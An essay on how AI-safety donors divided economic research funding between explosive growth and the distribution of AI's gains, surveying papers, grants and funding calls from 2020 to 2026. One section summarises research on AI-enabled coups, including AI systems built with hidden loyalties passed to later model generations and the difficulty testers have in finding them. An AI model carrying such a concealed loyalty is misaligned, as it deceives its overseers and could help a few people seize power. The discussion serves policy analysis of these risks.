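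Economists had already done some work on the subject, though. The bureau's 2019 volume on AI included a chapter on growth that discussed how automation might lead to explosive growth. It was written by Philippe Aghion, Charles Jones and Ben Jones, who later reviewed Davidson's report. Davidson built much of his case from published growth theory. A proper test of neglectedness would be to count the papers and grants on each subject in about 2020. Bibliographies and complaints can show that the literature on wages was much bigger, but not how much bigger, or what another dollar of funding would have achieved in either field.

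The question is also less neglected than it was. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, discusses a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two leading growth economists, on how bottlenecks in production could delay a growth explosion. Jones and Tonetti expect the gains to be small for decades, but they are modeling the question that Besiroglu said economists wouldn't study. Neglectedness therefore justifies what donors funded in 2020 better than what they fund now.

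Critics have a good reply even for 2020. Labor economists mostly asked which tasks a technology could take over, and what would happen to the people who did them while other work was still available. A typical paper measures exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. If 40% of a bookkeeper's tasks are exposed, a researcher might ask whether bookkeepers earn less or switch to the other 60%. Such a study can't show what anyone would live on if AI did every task in every occupation.

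A few economists have studied how income is distributed under full or nearly full automation. The 2026 paper on a post-labor economy cites "Robots Are Us: Some Economics of Human Replacement" (2015) and another study of income and inequality as automation approaches completeness. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) belongs to the same small line of work. The subject remains little studied despite thousands of studies of partial automation, just as explosive growth was little studied despite a large literature on ordinary growth.

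Besiroglu's explanation supports the critics here. If economists would not consider AI that replaces most workers, they neglected its effects on wages as well as on growth. Neglectedness can explain why donors passed over another study of factory robots, but not why they preferred to study growth rather than distribution under full automation. To justify that choice, defenders have to argue that growth was more important or more useful to know about.

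### Survival first

The argument from importance is that distribution matters only if people survive and remain in control. Berger and Oehlsen say that their organization concentrates on the highest-stakes risks, such as catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and is usually skeptical of regulation that would do little about the worst cases. They add that firms have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety, which leaves a gap for philanthropy to fill.

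Joel Becker of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, takes a harder line in *Economists, mobilize*, written under the name joelbkr. He tells economists that the most important questions are how soon AI could sharply speed up AI research, how soon superintelligence might follow, and what policy should do about both. He considers questions about labor central only where they affect the productive capacity that AI companies could soon control. Becker also quotes a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who wants economists to treat AI with an urgency comparable to the Second World War or COVID. The pandemic is a strange precedent for postponing questions of distribution, since Congress passed relief payments to households within weeks of the first American lockdowns.

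The fact that a catastrophe would make wages irrelevant doesn't by itself show that preventing one should come before improving distribution. Let p be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and v the value of the future if we do. The expected value of the future is p × v, which is 90 if p is 90% and v is 100. Raising p by one percentage point adds 1.0, and raising v by one percent adds 0.9. A 10% chance of catastrophe therefore reduces the value of improving distribution by only 10%. Survival comes first if the risk is high or unusually cheap to reduce, or if a good distribution would add little to the value of the future. Donors may believe all of these things, but they have to argue for them.

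Forethought's researchers use the same multiplication, and their guesses do not support focusing only on survival. Two of them estimated how much of the value of a near-best future we could expect if we avoided an AI takeover. Assuming AI research is fully automated in 2035, one guessed 27% and the other 6.8%, and both gave lower figures for 2027 and 2045. They stress that the numbers are rough. But on either estimate, a world that avoids takeover would still lose most of that value in expectation. One reason they give is that a very small group might hold too much power.

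Defenders have a better version of the argument, based on time. A government that fails to share a fortune this year can still tax and share it next year, but nobody can reverse extinction. A donor who can afford only one project should therefore work on the irreversible problem and leave distribution to later voters. This argument holds only if later voters still have the power to tax the owners of the machines.

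The main weakness of "survival first" is that it treats p and v as independent. Takeoff speed alone links them, since Forethought's researchers expect a fast takeoff to increase both the risk of AI takeover and the risk that a few people seize power. This gives defenders some support, because research on takeoff is then also useful for understanding distribution. But if the division of income and ownership itself affects the chance of catastrophe, work on distribution is partly work on survival. Suppose that sharing the gains widely would raise v from 90 to 100 and p from 85% to 90%. The value of the future would rise from 76.5 to 90, a gain of 13.5. A donor who assumes that distribution has no effect on survival would count a gain of only 8.5 and miss more than a third of the benefit.

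## The case that distribution is itself a catastrophic risk

People who see distribution as a cause of catastrophe deny that survival and a fair division of the gains are competing goals. But they mean different things by distribution. Some worry about unequal incomes, some about an economy that no longer needs human workers, and some about who will command the AI systems. The difference matters to a donor because a study of wages can reveal a lot about incomes but very little about who could use an army of robots to seize power.

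### From unequal incomes to existential risk

Schmidt and Juijn (2021), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, ask whether someone who cares only about total well-being has reason to reduce income inequality in rich countries. They try three discount rates, because the answer might depend on how much future well-being counts. At 5% a year, well-being fifty years from now counts about a twelfth as much as well-being today. At 0.2%, well-being a century away still counts for 82%. They find a good case for reducing inequality at both rates, partly because extra income matters more to the poor. At a rate of zero, which longtermists favor, the far future outweighs the present, so the main question is whether inequality affects existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

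Schmidt and Juijn think inequality raises catastrophic risk, mostly by weakening institutions. Rich people in a very unequal country can capture its legislature and courts and use them to enrich themselves. Everyone else comes to trust the government, and each other, less. Markets undersupply protection against pandemics and dangerous technology because it is a public good, so a country with a captured government and distrustful citizens gets less of it. Inequality may also polarize politics, which makes violent conflict more likely. Wars and arms races make leaders more likely to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to launch an AI system before anyone knows how to control it.

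Some evidence supports the early steps of the argument. Schmidt and Juijn cite Bonica and colleagues, who found a correlation of up to 0.95 between income inequality and polarization in the US House of Representatives. They also cite Matthew Kahn's finding that more equal countries suffer fewer deaths in natural disasters than less equal countries with the same GDP. They warn that polarization may instead cause inequality, or that something else may cause both. The step from bad government to extinction is the weakest, since nobody can test it. They call their long-term argument somewhat speculative, and they don't claim that reducing inequality is the best way to protect the future.

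An invented example shows why a longtermist might care anyway. Suppose existential risk this century is 10%, a quarter of that risk depends on how well governments work, and a fairer tax system would reduce that quarter by 4%. Total risk then falls by

0.10 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.001,

or a tenth of a percentage point, which a longtermist could value at billions of future lives. But nobody has measured the 25% or the 4%, and a donor who could get the same reduction more cheaply by stockpiling vaccines should buy vaccines.

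Schmidt and Juijn also consider the objection that wealthy donors pay for much of the work on existential risk, citing Open Philanthropy as an example. They reply that a country could make incomes a good deal more equal and still have big donors. They think equality is slightly more likely to raise growth than to lower it, but they leave open whether faster growth would make the world safer. Even their argument for reducing inequality therefore needs research on growth.

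### When states no longer need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) is more concerned with dependence than with inequality. People influence governments and companies openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need staff and customers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers.

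AI could remove governments' need for their citizens. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens productive, and if machines do its policing, it also has less reason to fear mass protest. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because each company or ministry that replaces people with AI is following its own incentives, and those that hold back lose out to competitors.

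Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare government dependence on AI revenue to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse governments than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil gains little from educating people, and one funded by AI would gain even less, because oil companies still need some workers. Drago and Laine suggest watching tax revenue for early signs of such dependence. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75%.

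Yet oil states have turned out very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of rulers like Oman's to the threat of revolt. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, did better still, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

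Drago and Laine accept that an incentive to neglect people doesn't guarantee neglect, and their argument is most open to challenge on this point. They cite research finding that countries that were already fairly democratic when they discovered oil avoided the loss of democracy that most others suffered. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, is an old democracy, so its future may look more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's. Politicians also court retirees, who do little paid work and no military service. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army and hospitals, and retirees live in countries that still depend on their children's work. Nobody knows how long democracy would last in a country that didn't need its people's work. Drago and Laine also doubt that revolt would protect people, because AI surveillance and cheap drones could make an uprising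 hopeless.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. He argues that they include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that makes them better. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and organize, but they answered that companies would use their growing wealth to shape politics and public opinion, and that governments might use AI to break up protests before they mattered. This explains well why resistance might fail late in the process, but it is less convincing about the early years, when workers still have jobs and can strike. But Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives.

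### Rich but powerless

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people could lose influence over the economy. In "relative disempowerment", people still live well on shares or government payments while AI systems make more and more of the economy's decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people can't afford necessities because AI systems and the companies that run them outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials.

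The two can overlap. Suppose that people do all the spending today, and that their income then grows by 5% a year while total spending, including purchases by automated companies for their own use, grows by 30%. After ten years people are 63% richer, but their share of spending has fallen to

(1.05 / 1.30)^10 ≈ 12%.

They can buy more of whatever factories make cheaply. But nobody can manufacture more land, and if its price rises in line with total spending, the same fraction of their income buys only 12% as much land as before.

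Being powerless could be terrible even for people who are rich. The researcher Rose Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours a future in which voters elect whoever offers the nicest benefits and are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The obvious worry, even for someone who cares mainly about living standards, is that the benefits last only as long as the oligarchs want them to. Kulveit and colleagues also count the loss of control itself as an enormous loss, even if nobody's quality of life declines.

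Redistribution could relieve poverty while making citizens more dependent on the government. A government funded by taxes on its citizens has to keep them reasonably cooperative, but one that collects its money from AI companies and sends everyone a check has economic leverage over the recipients. Giving citizens shares instead might help, since owners depend less on official favor, but shares are valuable only to the extent that courts enforce shareholders' rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

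This complicates the critics' case against safety donors. If people can have income without influence, a donor could pay for excellent research on wages and basic income and still miss the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Research on ownership, taxation and political institutions would be more useful. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring AI's share of GDP, separately from the shares going to labor and capital, and the fraction of big corporate decisions that AI systems make.

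### Taking power without helpers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) deals with a much faster loss of power. Its three authors include Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's reports on explosive growth and takeoff speeds, and Hadshar.

Even dictators need help to rule. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can resign and workers can strike. AI could make these helpers unnecessary in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its systems and have each generation pass it on to the next, until some of them were running military equipment. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or hack military robots. This group wouldn't have to wait for any government or army to adopt AI. They might not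 need a large force either, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a successful coup when other units stayed out of it.

The argument assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking, and that safeguards fail. Forethought's researchers expect armies to test autonomous weapons carefully, but they doubt that testers could reliably find a loyalty that a more advanced company had carefully hidden. They think precautions could reduce the risk to very low levels if work starts early enough.

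A president could stage such a coup in a country with full employment and high wages. Even if every citizen owned an equal share of the leading AI company, its chief executive could still give secret orders to its systems. Forethought's recommendations include independent audits for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and making sure that no one person directs enough military AI systems to stage a coup. These recommendations have little to do with taxes or incomes. The research on coups is therefore a strong reason to care about who controls AI, but a weak reason to fund the studies of wages and inequality that critics say donors neglected.

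*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's longer article for 80,000 Hours, describes three separate routes to a world in which very few people make all the important decisions: power grabs, economic forces, and the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening. Each makes the others easier. For example, wealth buys political influence, and control of a government makes it easier to get rich. The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which route matters most.

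Hadshar also notes that seizing one government isn't the same as controlling the world, since no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP. But a country with a monopoly on advanced AI might simply outgrow the rest. Suppose a country starts with 25% of world output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. Its output begins at a third of everyone else's and has to reach 99 times everyone else's before the country has 99% of the total. That takes

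ln(297) / ln(1.30 / 1.03) ≈ 24 years.

Hadshar lists complications that make this less likely, and other countries would surely try to copy or steal the technology long before then. Still, someone studying the possibility would need a growth model, so growth research can help research on power here.

### An AI economy that never takes off

The growth forecasts may depend on distribution. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a future in which inequality exceeds anything in history and AI brings no growth takeoff. The essay is about a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and is not meant as a forecast.

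In Carvalho's story, governments badly need growth and fear falling behind their rivals, so they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. A few companies use this advantage to absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. They can then punish a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. Elites no longer need workers or soldiers, so they have no reason to support a basic income and may benefit from undoing reforms such as public education. Finally, people who can't compete with AI invest less in learning and have fewer successful people to learn from, so human productivity collapses. If AI is cheap to build and copy, the companies will have trouble dominating the economy, but Carvalho thinks institutions and human skills could still decay.

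The collapse of skills makes it possible for output to fall. Suppose people produce $60 of every $100 of output and AI produces $40. If AI's output doubles to $80 while people's output drops by three-quarters to $15, total output falls to $95, and most of it belongs to the owners of AI. If AI's output instead grows tenfold to $400, total output rises to $415 despite the same collapse in skills. Output shrinks only if AI is good enough to discourage people from learning but not good enough to replace what they would have produced. That could happen for a while, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that elites no longer need anyone, because if AI can do all the work, human skills could vanish without reducing output much. Carvalho's warning about inequality holds in more cases than his warning about growth, because a few owners could take nearly everything in a booming economy too.

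He mainly recommends competition policy, along with changes to political institutions. Both would be worth studying even if output never fell, because they address who controls AI as well as who profits from it.

### Sharing the gains during a race

Redistribution might also do nothing to slow a race to build AI. Suppose two rival countries each earn $500 billion a year from AI. If one gives $200 billion to its citizens, it has $300 billion left to invest, while its rival still has $500 billion. Drago and Laine similarly warn that a country that taxed AI to pay for a basic income could fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to work poorly unless most countries adopt them. Voters who receive an AI dividend may even support the race more, because winning would raise their income.

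Schmidt and Juijn's argument is a partial reply. If equal societies are more trusting and cooperative, they may find it easier to agree on limits with other countries. Schmidt and Juijn cite research showing that more equal countries give more foreign aid and score better on an index of peacefulness. But generosity with aid is poor evidence that a country would give up a lead in a technology with military uses. A donor worried mainly about a race should probably fund work on international agreements directly, and support redistribution for other reasons.

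### A broader agenda, with little on wages

Some of the people closest to safety donors now want to study more than AI takeover. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, urged the movement to adopt the mission of making the transition to a society with AGI go well. He suggested that at least 30% of its teaching material cover causes other than AI safety, biological risk, animal welfare and global health. He also suggested that perhaps 15% of its people work mainly on newer causes, rising to 30% or more over time. The causes he proposed include AI-enabled coups, the preservation of democracy, gradual disempowerment, AI welfare and space governance.

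MacAskill's case rests heavily on how neglected the problem is. Technical AI safety has established fellowships that can lead to very high salaries, but people who want to work on preventing coups have almost no such path. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration from AI. 80,000 Hours now lists that risk among its core problems and gradual disempowerment among its emerging priorities.

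MacAskill named power as a subject in its own right, but not wages, taxes or the ownership of AI companies. He came closest when he said that people working on global development could think about how to structure the transition to benefit the global poor as much as possible. An economist could make a good case that research on who will own the machines belongs under coups or gradual disempowerment, but it would be harder to make that case for research on falling wages in a country with secure elections.

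## What was funded and published from 2020 to 2026

Safety donors funded a good deal of the research on distribution as well as research on growth, although they seldom asked for the distributional work. Everyone in this dispute assumes that these donors funded more research on growth than on distribution. Checking that assumption requires finding out who wrote each paper, when, and who paid for it.

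### Staff reports and grants

Open Philanthropy's own staff wrote the best-known reports on growth and timing. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a mathematical model to the long history of world output, and Cotra circulated her draft on AI timelines. Davidson's two reports followed in 2021 and 2023. None of the four is mainly about distribution. Open Philanthropy paid for them through salaries, so counting only its grants underestimates what it spent on growth and timing.

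Epoch AI, which began in 2022, publishes much of the data on compute trends. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine payments from Coefficient Giving, totaling about $13.2 million in 2022–2024 and $34.6 million in 2025–2026, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Jaan Tallinn gave another $600,000 in January 2025. In 2023, Epoch researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth.

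Besides its work on growth and timing, Epoch writes mathematics tests for AI systems and keeps a public record of data centers, for which Coefficient Giving gave $2.7 million in March 2026. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the investment firm Bridgewater have hired it. Epoch depends on safety donors, but it also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it does slightly better financially when AI companies do well.

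Much of the distributional research came from groups that the same donors supported. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started at Oxford University and is now an independent nonprofit in London. In January 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at GovAI proposed a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Open Philanthropy was supporting GovAI by May 2020 and later added $2.5 million over two years. Good Ventures lists further grants of $3 million and then $2.5 million, and its *GovAI* (2025) records another $2.8 million in June 2025. These four grants total $10.8 million. All were for general support or for building the field, so GovAI could decide how much to spend on economics.

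GovAI at first spent little on economics. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists economics as an "emerging" area, and risk management, computing power and the regulation of advanced AI as core work. By the *Annual Report 2025* (2026), economics was one of six main workstreams, and GovAI planned to hire more people for it. GovAI's donors in 2025 included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors.

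Sam Manning, a researcher at GovAI, co-wrote a study of how well American workers could adapt if AI took their jobs. His staff page also lists papers on income inequality in the United States and on how countries could share AI's benefits, and one on whether automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Even his salary would be hard to classify as funding for either growth forecasts or research on distribution.

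The same is true of Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. JVI's short biography, *Anton Korinek*, describes him as GovAI's lead on the economics of AI and lists growth, labor markets and inequality as his subjects. He and Philip Trammell surveyed what economic theory implies for growth, wages and the labor share if AI becomes transformative. Trammell worked at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research group that Open Philanthropy helped fund, and the institute circulated a first version of the survey in 2020. The institute also released Schmidt and Juijn's paper on inequality and existential risk as a working paper.

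Korinek has also had direct support. Future of Life Institute's *University of Virginia* (2025) records a $109,564 grant for his research on the economics of transformative AI. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from advanced AI, so this too is AI safety funding. His university has helped him set up a research center on the subject, according to University of Virginia's *UVA Economics Professor Named to TIME’s List of Most Influential People*.

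### Two research agendas

Research agendas list questions that economists thought worth studying, whether or not the work was later funded. The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) gives growth and inequality similar space. On AI, the institute asks how likely it is that tasks nobody can automate will prevent explosive growth, how governments should regulate a technology they are still learning about, and how AI will affect inequality and political institutions. A separate list on long-term welfare includes whether the economy could shift to much faster growth, citing Roodman and Davidson, and how growth and inequality affect catastrophic risk.

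None of the institute's questions is devoted to wages. The institute looked for questions that earlier research had left relatively unexplored, and it noted that economists had already done important work on AI and labor markets. The defenders make the same argument from neglectedness, yet the institute's document includes inequality. This suggests that a researcher could accept that argument as a reason not to fund another study of jobs without concluding that distribution as a whole was already heavily studied.

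In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a late-2024 draft of the agenda they published in 2025, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal cover even more topics. They list four questions about economic growth, one about invention, three about income distribution and two about the concentration of economic and political power. They recommend tracking the labor share and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, alongside computing power and energy use.

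Stanford's Digital Economy Lab funded the draft, which also has indirect links to safety donors. The authors thank participants in a March 2024 workshop on the economics of transformative AI, and Good Ventures has funded a Stanford workshop on the same subject. Trammell was a research assistant on the draft, and Korinek lists GovAI as one of his affiliations. The draft also draws on the growth research, citing Davidson's 2021 report for the idea that transformative AI might mean annual growth of at least 30%.

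The table lists prominent works and agendas by date, with whoever funded them or employed their authors. Each column is ordered separately, so works in the same row may be unrelated.

| Growth, timelines and compute | Distribution |
|---|---|
| 2020: Roodman on the history of world output (Open Philanthropy staff) | 2020: O'Keefe and colleagues on the windfall clause (GovAI, then at Oxford) |
| 2020: Cotra on timelines (Open Philanthropy staff) | 2020: Trammell and Korinek on growth, wages and the labor share (Global Priorities Institute) |
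| 2021: Davidson on explosive growth (Open Philanthropy staff) | 2021: Schmidt and Juijn on inequality (Global Priorities Institute) |
| 2022: Epoch AI on compute trends (Open Philanthropy, from June 2022) | 2024: GovAI and OpenAI researchers on which jobs are exposed to AI (their employers) |
| 2023: Davidson on takeoff speeds (Open Philanthropy staff) | 2024: GovAI on sharing benefits between countries (Open Philanthropy, Longview and others) |
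| 2023: Erdil and Besiroglu on explosive growth (Epoch AI, mostly with Open Philanthropy's money) | 2024: Global Priorities Institute, inequality questions in its agenda (Open Philanthropy among its donors) |
| 2024: Global Priorities Institute, growth questions in its agenda (Open Philanthropy among its donors) | 2025: GovAI on which companies are exposed to AI (Coefficient Giving, Longview and others) |
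| 2026: Epoch AI on data centers (Coefficient Giving) | 2025: Brynjolfsson and colleagues, distribution questions in their agenda (Stanford Digital Economy Lab) |

The columns are the same length because the table is a selection. In a full list, the left column would be much longer, since Epoch has published a steady stream of reports and data. The right column would be longer still if it included ordinary labor economics, which depends little on safety donors. The more telling difference is that Open Philanthropy's staff wrote four of the eight entries on the left and none on the right.

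### What Coefficient Giving asked for

A call for proposals shows what a funder wants better than a general grant does, because the funder has to write down what it will and won't support. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on the real-world impacts of large language models closed in May 2024 after leading to $2 million in grants. Cotra drafted most of the text, with help from Davidson and others.

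They suggested randomized trials of whether language models make people more productive, surveys of how people use them, expert forecasts, and collections of indicators such as AI revenues and interest rates. One article they held up as an example was about whether AI would replace technology workers. But none of the projects they suggested was designed to find out whose pay would rise or fall.

The grants followed the same pattern. Open Philanthropy gave $266,805 to Carnegie Mellon University for a database of how people use language models, and $133,402 to the University of California, Santa Barbara, for related work. It also gave $115,887 to Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, for surveys and interviews. These three grants make up about a quarter of the $2 million.

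Research like this is hard to classify. If a trial finds that an AI assistant halves the time a programmer takes to finish a job, a forecaster learns something about how useful AI is. To learn who gains, a researcher would also have to find out whether the employer raised the programmer's pay, cut its prices, kept the difference as profit, or dismissed another programmer.

Coefficient Giving set more explicit limits in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on January 25, 2026. The request covered technical tools for governance, government policy, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis, including takeoff speeds and timelines. It excluded work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". Initial grants were usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

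Coefficient Giving wanted projects that could help people understand or reduce catastrophic risks, though it acknowledged that many others might improve the results of society's wider adoption of AI. An economic study of how soon AI could automate research would have fitted the call. A legal study of AI companies' market power might also have fitted, since the legal area included antitrust, but it would have needed to connect market power to catastrophe. An economic study of how far bookkeepers' wages would fall had little chance.

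Coefficient Giving made the exclusion less clear by restating it "in other terms" as a preference for work on AI's impacts at the scale of transformative AI. A test of scale differs from a test of catastrophe. A worldwide collapse of wages would be a change on the scale of the industrial revolution even if it killed nobody and left every government standing, so it would meet the first test but might not meet the second. Applicants who read the whole call would have known that the catastrophe test was the one that mattered.

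Coefficient Giving also told applicants that familiarity with the perspective behind its AI grants would probably improve their chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. It closed the call so that staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps and less time sorting through applications, not because it had lost interest in these subjects.

Economists could also seek support through Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which lists research on the economics of AI among the fields it aims to strengthen. Its hypothetical examples include a conference where economists would apply their methods to transformative AI, and a workshop on how to govern explosive growth. Such a workshop would almost certainly have to address taxation and ownership. But the program mainly pays for training, events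 and publications that bring people into a field, and leaves the research itself to other programs.

### The June 2026 call

In June 2026 Coefficient Giving finally asked explicitly for research on how AI's gains are distributed, through its global health and wellbeing staff rather than its AI staff. Its *Request for Proposals* on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI offered $10–30 million, with applications due by August 21. It focused on people in poor countries, but projects about rich countries were also eligible.

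Many of the suggested projects are about who gains and loses from AI. One would study how poorer countries could collect taxes as revenue from labor shrinks. Another would survey pay, hours and employment in call centers, software outsourcing and content moderation every quarter. A larger grant might pay a team to redesign a country's cash transfers for a time when AI disrupts its labor market, or to design an international institution that would bring AI's benefits to the poor.

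In the call, Coefficient Giving describes explosive growth as one possible future. It writes that such growth could make it technically possible to end global poverty quickly, but that nobody could assume the gains would be shared. In another scenario, AI takes over the service exports that poor countries might have used to grow richer. A country with many young people would then have fewer jobs for them and less tax revenue to pay for their health care.

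The call did not cover catastrophic risk. *Coefficient Giving RFP* (Mousa, 2026), which announced the call, directed work on extinction-level threats to the organization's Navigating Transformative AI fund. Coefficient Giving therefore divided the subject by severity, assigning catastrophes to its AI staff and large but survivable changes to its health staff. Gradual disempowerment could belong to either, because a state that loses its tax base as machines replace workers has a public finance problem, and its citizens may also be losing their influence over it.

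Coefficient Giving admitted that the vast majority of its work on health, science and economic growth did not focus on the possibility of transformative AI. This is odd, since it had published Davidson's report on explosive growth five years earlier. The staff who thought most about transformative AI worked on catastrophic risks, while those who thought most about poverty mostly planned for a world that would go on much as before.

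The $30 million is the maximum for a program that covers more than distributional research. Several of the suggested projects are about clinical trials, drug regulation and medical data. Coefficient Giving also preferred new organizations and practical work to academic papers, and said it was very unlikely to support research without a clear path to impact.

Other safety donors have moved less. EA Funds, which pools donations from effective altruists, replaced its Long-Term Future Fund in 2026 with a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The new one started with about $1 million and prioritizes catastrophic risk, including "post-AGI governance", which could cover some questions about power and ownership. EA Funds expects to make only a small minority of the new fund's grants for work on other effects of AI.

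Coefficient Giving expected to direct roughly $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI grants in 2026. Most of that money funds work outside economics, so the total doesn't show how economic research is divided between growth and distribution.

### The AI companies' money

The largest sums for work on how AI's gains are distributed now come from organizations tied to AI companies. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* (May 2026), Siddarth and Zaremba announced an initial $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation to measure AI's effects on the economy, help workers and communities through disruption, and find new ways to share the gains.

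Siddarth and Zaremba ask whether the value AI creates will go to workers as wages, to companies as profits, to consumers as lower prices, to governments as taxes, or to owners of capital. They want better public statistics on employment and pay, including in poor countries. They also propose studying taxes on capital instead of labor, public wealth funds like those of Norway and Alaska, and dividends that would rise automatically if labor's share of income fell. The foundation planned to spend through grants, open calls and partnerships, and did not set a size for individual projects.

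Anthropic published the research agenda for its $200 million fund in July 2026. The agenda's five priorities are AI in the workplace, help for people changing jobs, income support, ownership stakes for workers, and public investment. Anthropic mostly wants to fund large field experiments and pilots. Researchers might vary how companies introduce AI, comparing designs that workers helped shape with designs that managers imposed. They might expand a retraining program across a whole state as a "fire drill" for mass layoffs, or pay people a livable income for years to see what happens when income no longer depends on work.

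Most projects will receive $5–30 million, and none will receive less than $1 million. At those sizes the fund could pay for roughly seven to forty projects. Anthropic chose large grants partly because it had found many small ones hard to manage. The Future of Life Institute's grant to Korinek was about a ninth of the $1 million minimum.

Both funders have a financial interest in the answers. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a heavy tax on AI profits could reduce its own wealth. Anthropic invites research on taxing corporate profits, capital gains, computing power and tokens (the units of text in which AI companies measure and sell their services), and on who would ultimately bear the cost. If a study found that customers and workers would pay most of a token tax, Anthropic could use the result to argue against one.

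That is no reason to reject such a study. A company that wanted to avoid the subject would be unlikely to offer $200 million for trials of it, and researchers outside the company will run the experiments. Anthropic has asked them to publish results at important stages instead of waiting until the end, and the OpenAI Foundation has promised to strengthen an independent field. A biased choice of topics would be harder to detect than a biased result. For example, neither funder proposed research on competition policy in its announcement, though breaking up a dominant AI company or opening its market to rivals would also change who receives the gains. Both say they welcome ideas beyond the ones they list, and an application on antitrust would test whether they would fund one.

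Philanthropies not backed by AI companies work on a smaller scale. Schmidt Sciences has given more than $3 million for research on AI and jobs, and chose the projects with help from economists including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor.

### What a fair count needs

The imbalance can be measured in papers, staff time or dollars. Papers are the easiest to count but the least informative measure, since a short note about chip prices would count as much as Davidson's report on explosive growth. Staff time would be better because it would include in-house work, but few organizations publish how their employees spend their time. Spending figures are easier to find, although splitting a general grant between subjects takes guesswork.

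A reasonable rule for mixed research is to call a study distributional if it could find that one group gained while another lost. Trammell and Korinek's survey would then count as both growth and distributional research, because it covers wages and the labor share as well as growth. GovAI's work on sharing AI's benefits between countries would count as distributional, but its 2025 trial of AI tools for legal work would not, because the trial measured how much more productive the tools made people. GovAI's study of how many of a company's tasks AI could affect is a borderline case, because it shows who is exposed to AI but not who gains or loses. Some of the work GovAI files under economics would therefore count as neither growth nor distributional research.

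A rough calculation for 2024 shows how much depends on the guesswork. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $4.1 million that year, and GovAI spent $6.07 million from all its donors. Suppose half of Epoch's grant paid for work on growth, timing and compute, and a tenth of GovAI's spending paid for distributional work. The ratio is then

(0.5 × 4.13) / (0.1 × 6.07) ≈ 3.4.

If all of Epoch's grant counts, but only a twentieth of GovAI's spending, the ratio is about 14. To reverse the imbalance under the first assumption about Epoch, GovAI would need to have spent more than a third of its budget on distribution, in a year when it still called economics an emerging area. The imbalance between these two groups clearly favors growth, though its size is very uncertain. The calculation leaves out Open Philanthropy's in-house research, which would add to the growth side, and the Global Priorities Institute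 and Stanford, where the money supported both kinds of research.

For 2020–2024, the record supports a limited version of the critics' claim. The economic questions that Open Philanthropy, the largest safety donor, assigned to its staff and included in its contest and its call on language models were about growth, timing, risk and what AI could do. GovAI and the Global Priorities Institute both produced some distributional research with its support, starting in 2020, but mostly because Open Philanthropy gave general support to people who were interested in the subject. The amounts were probably small.

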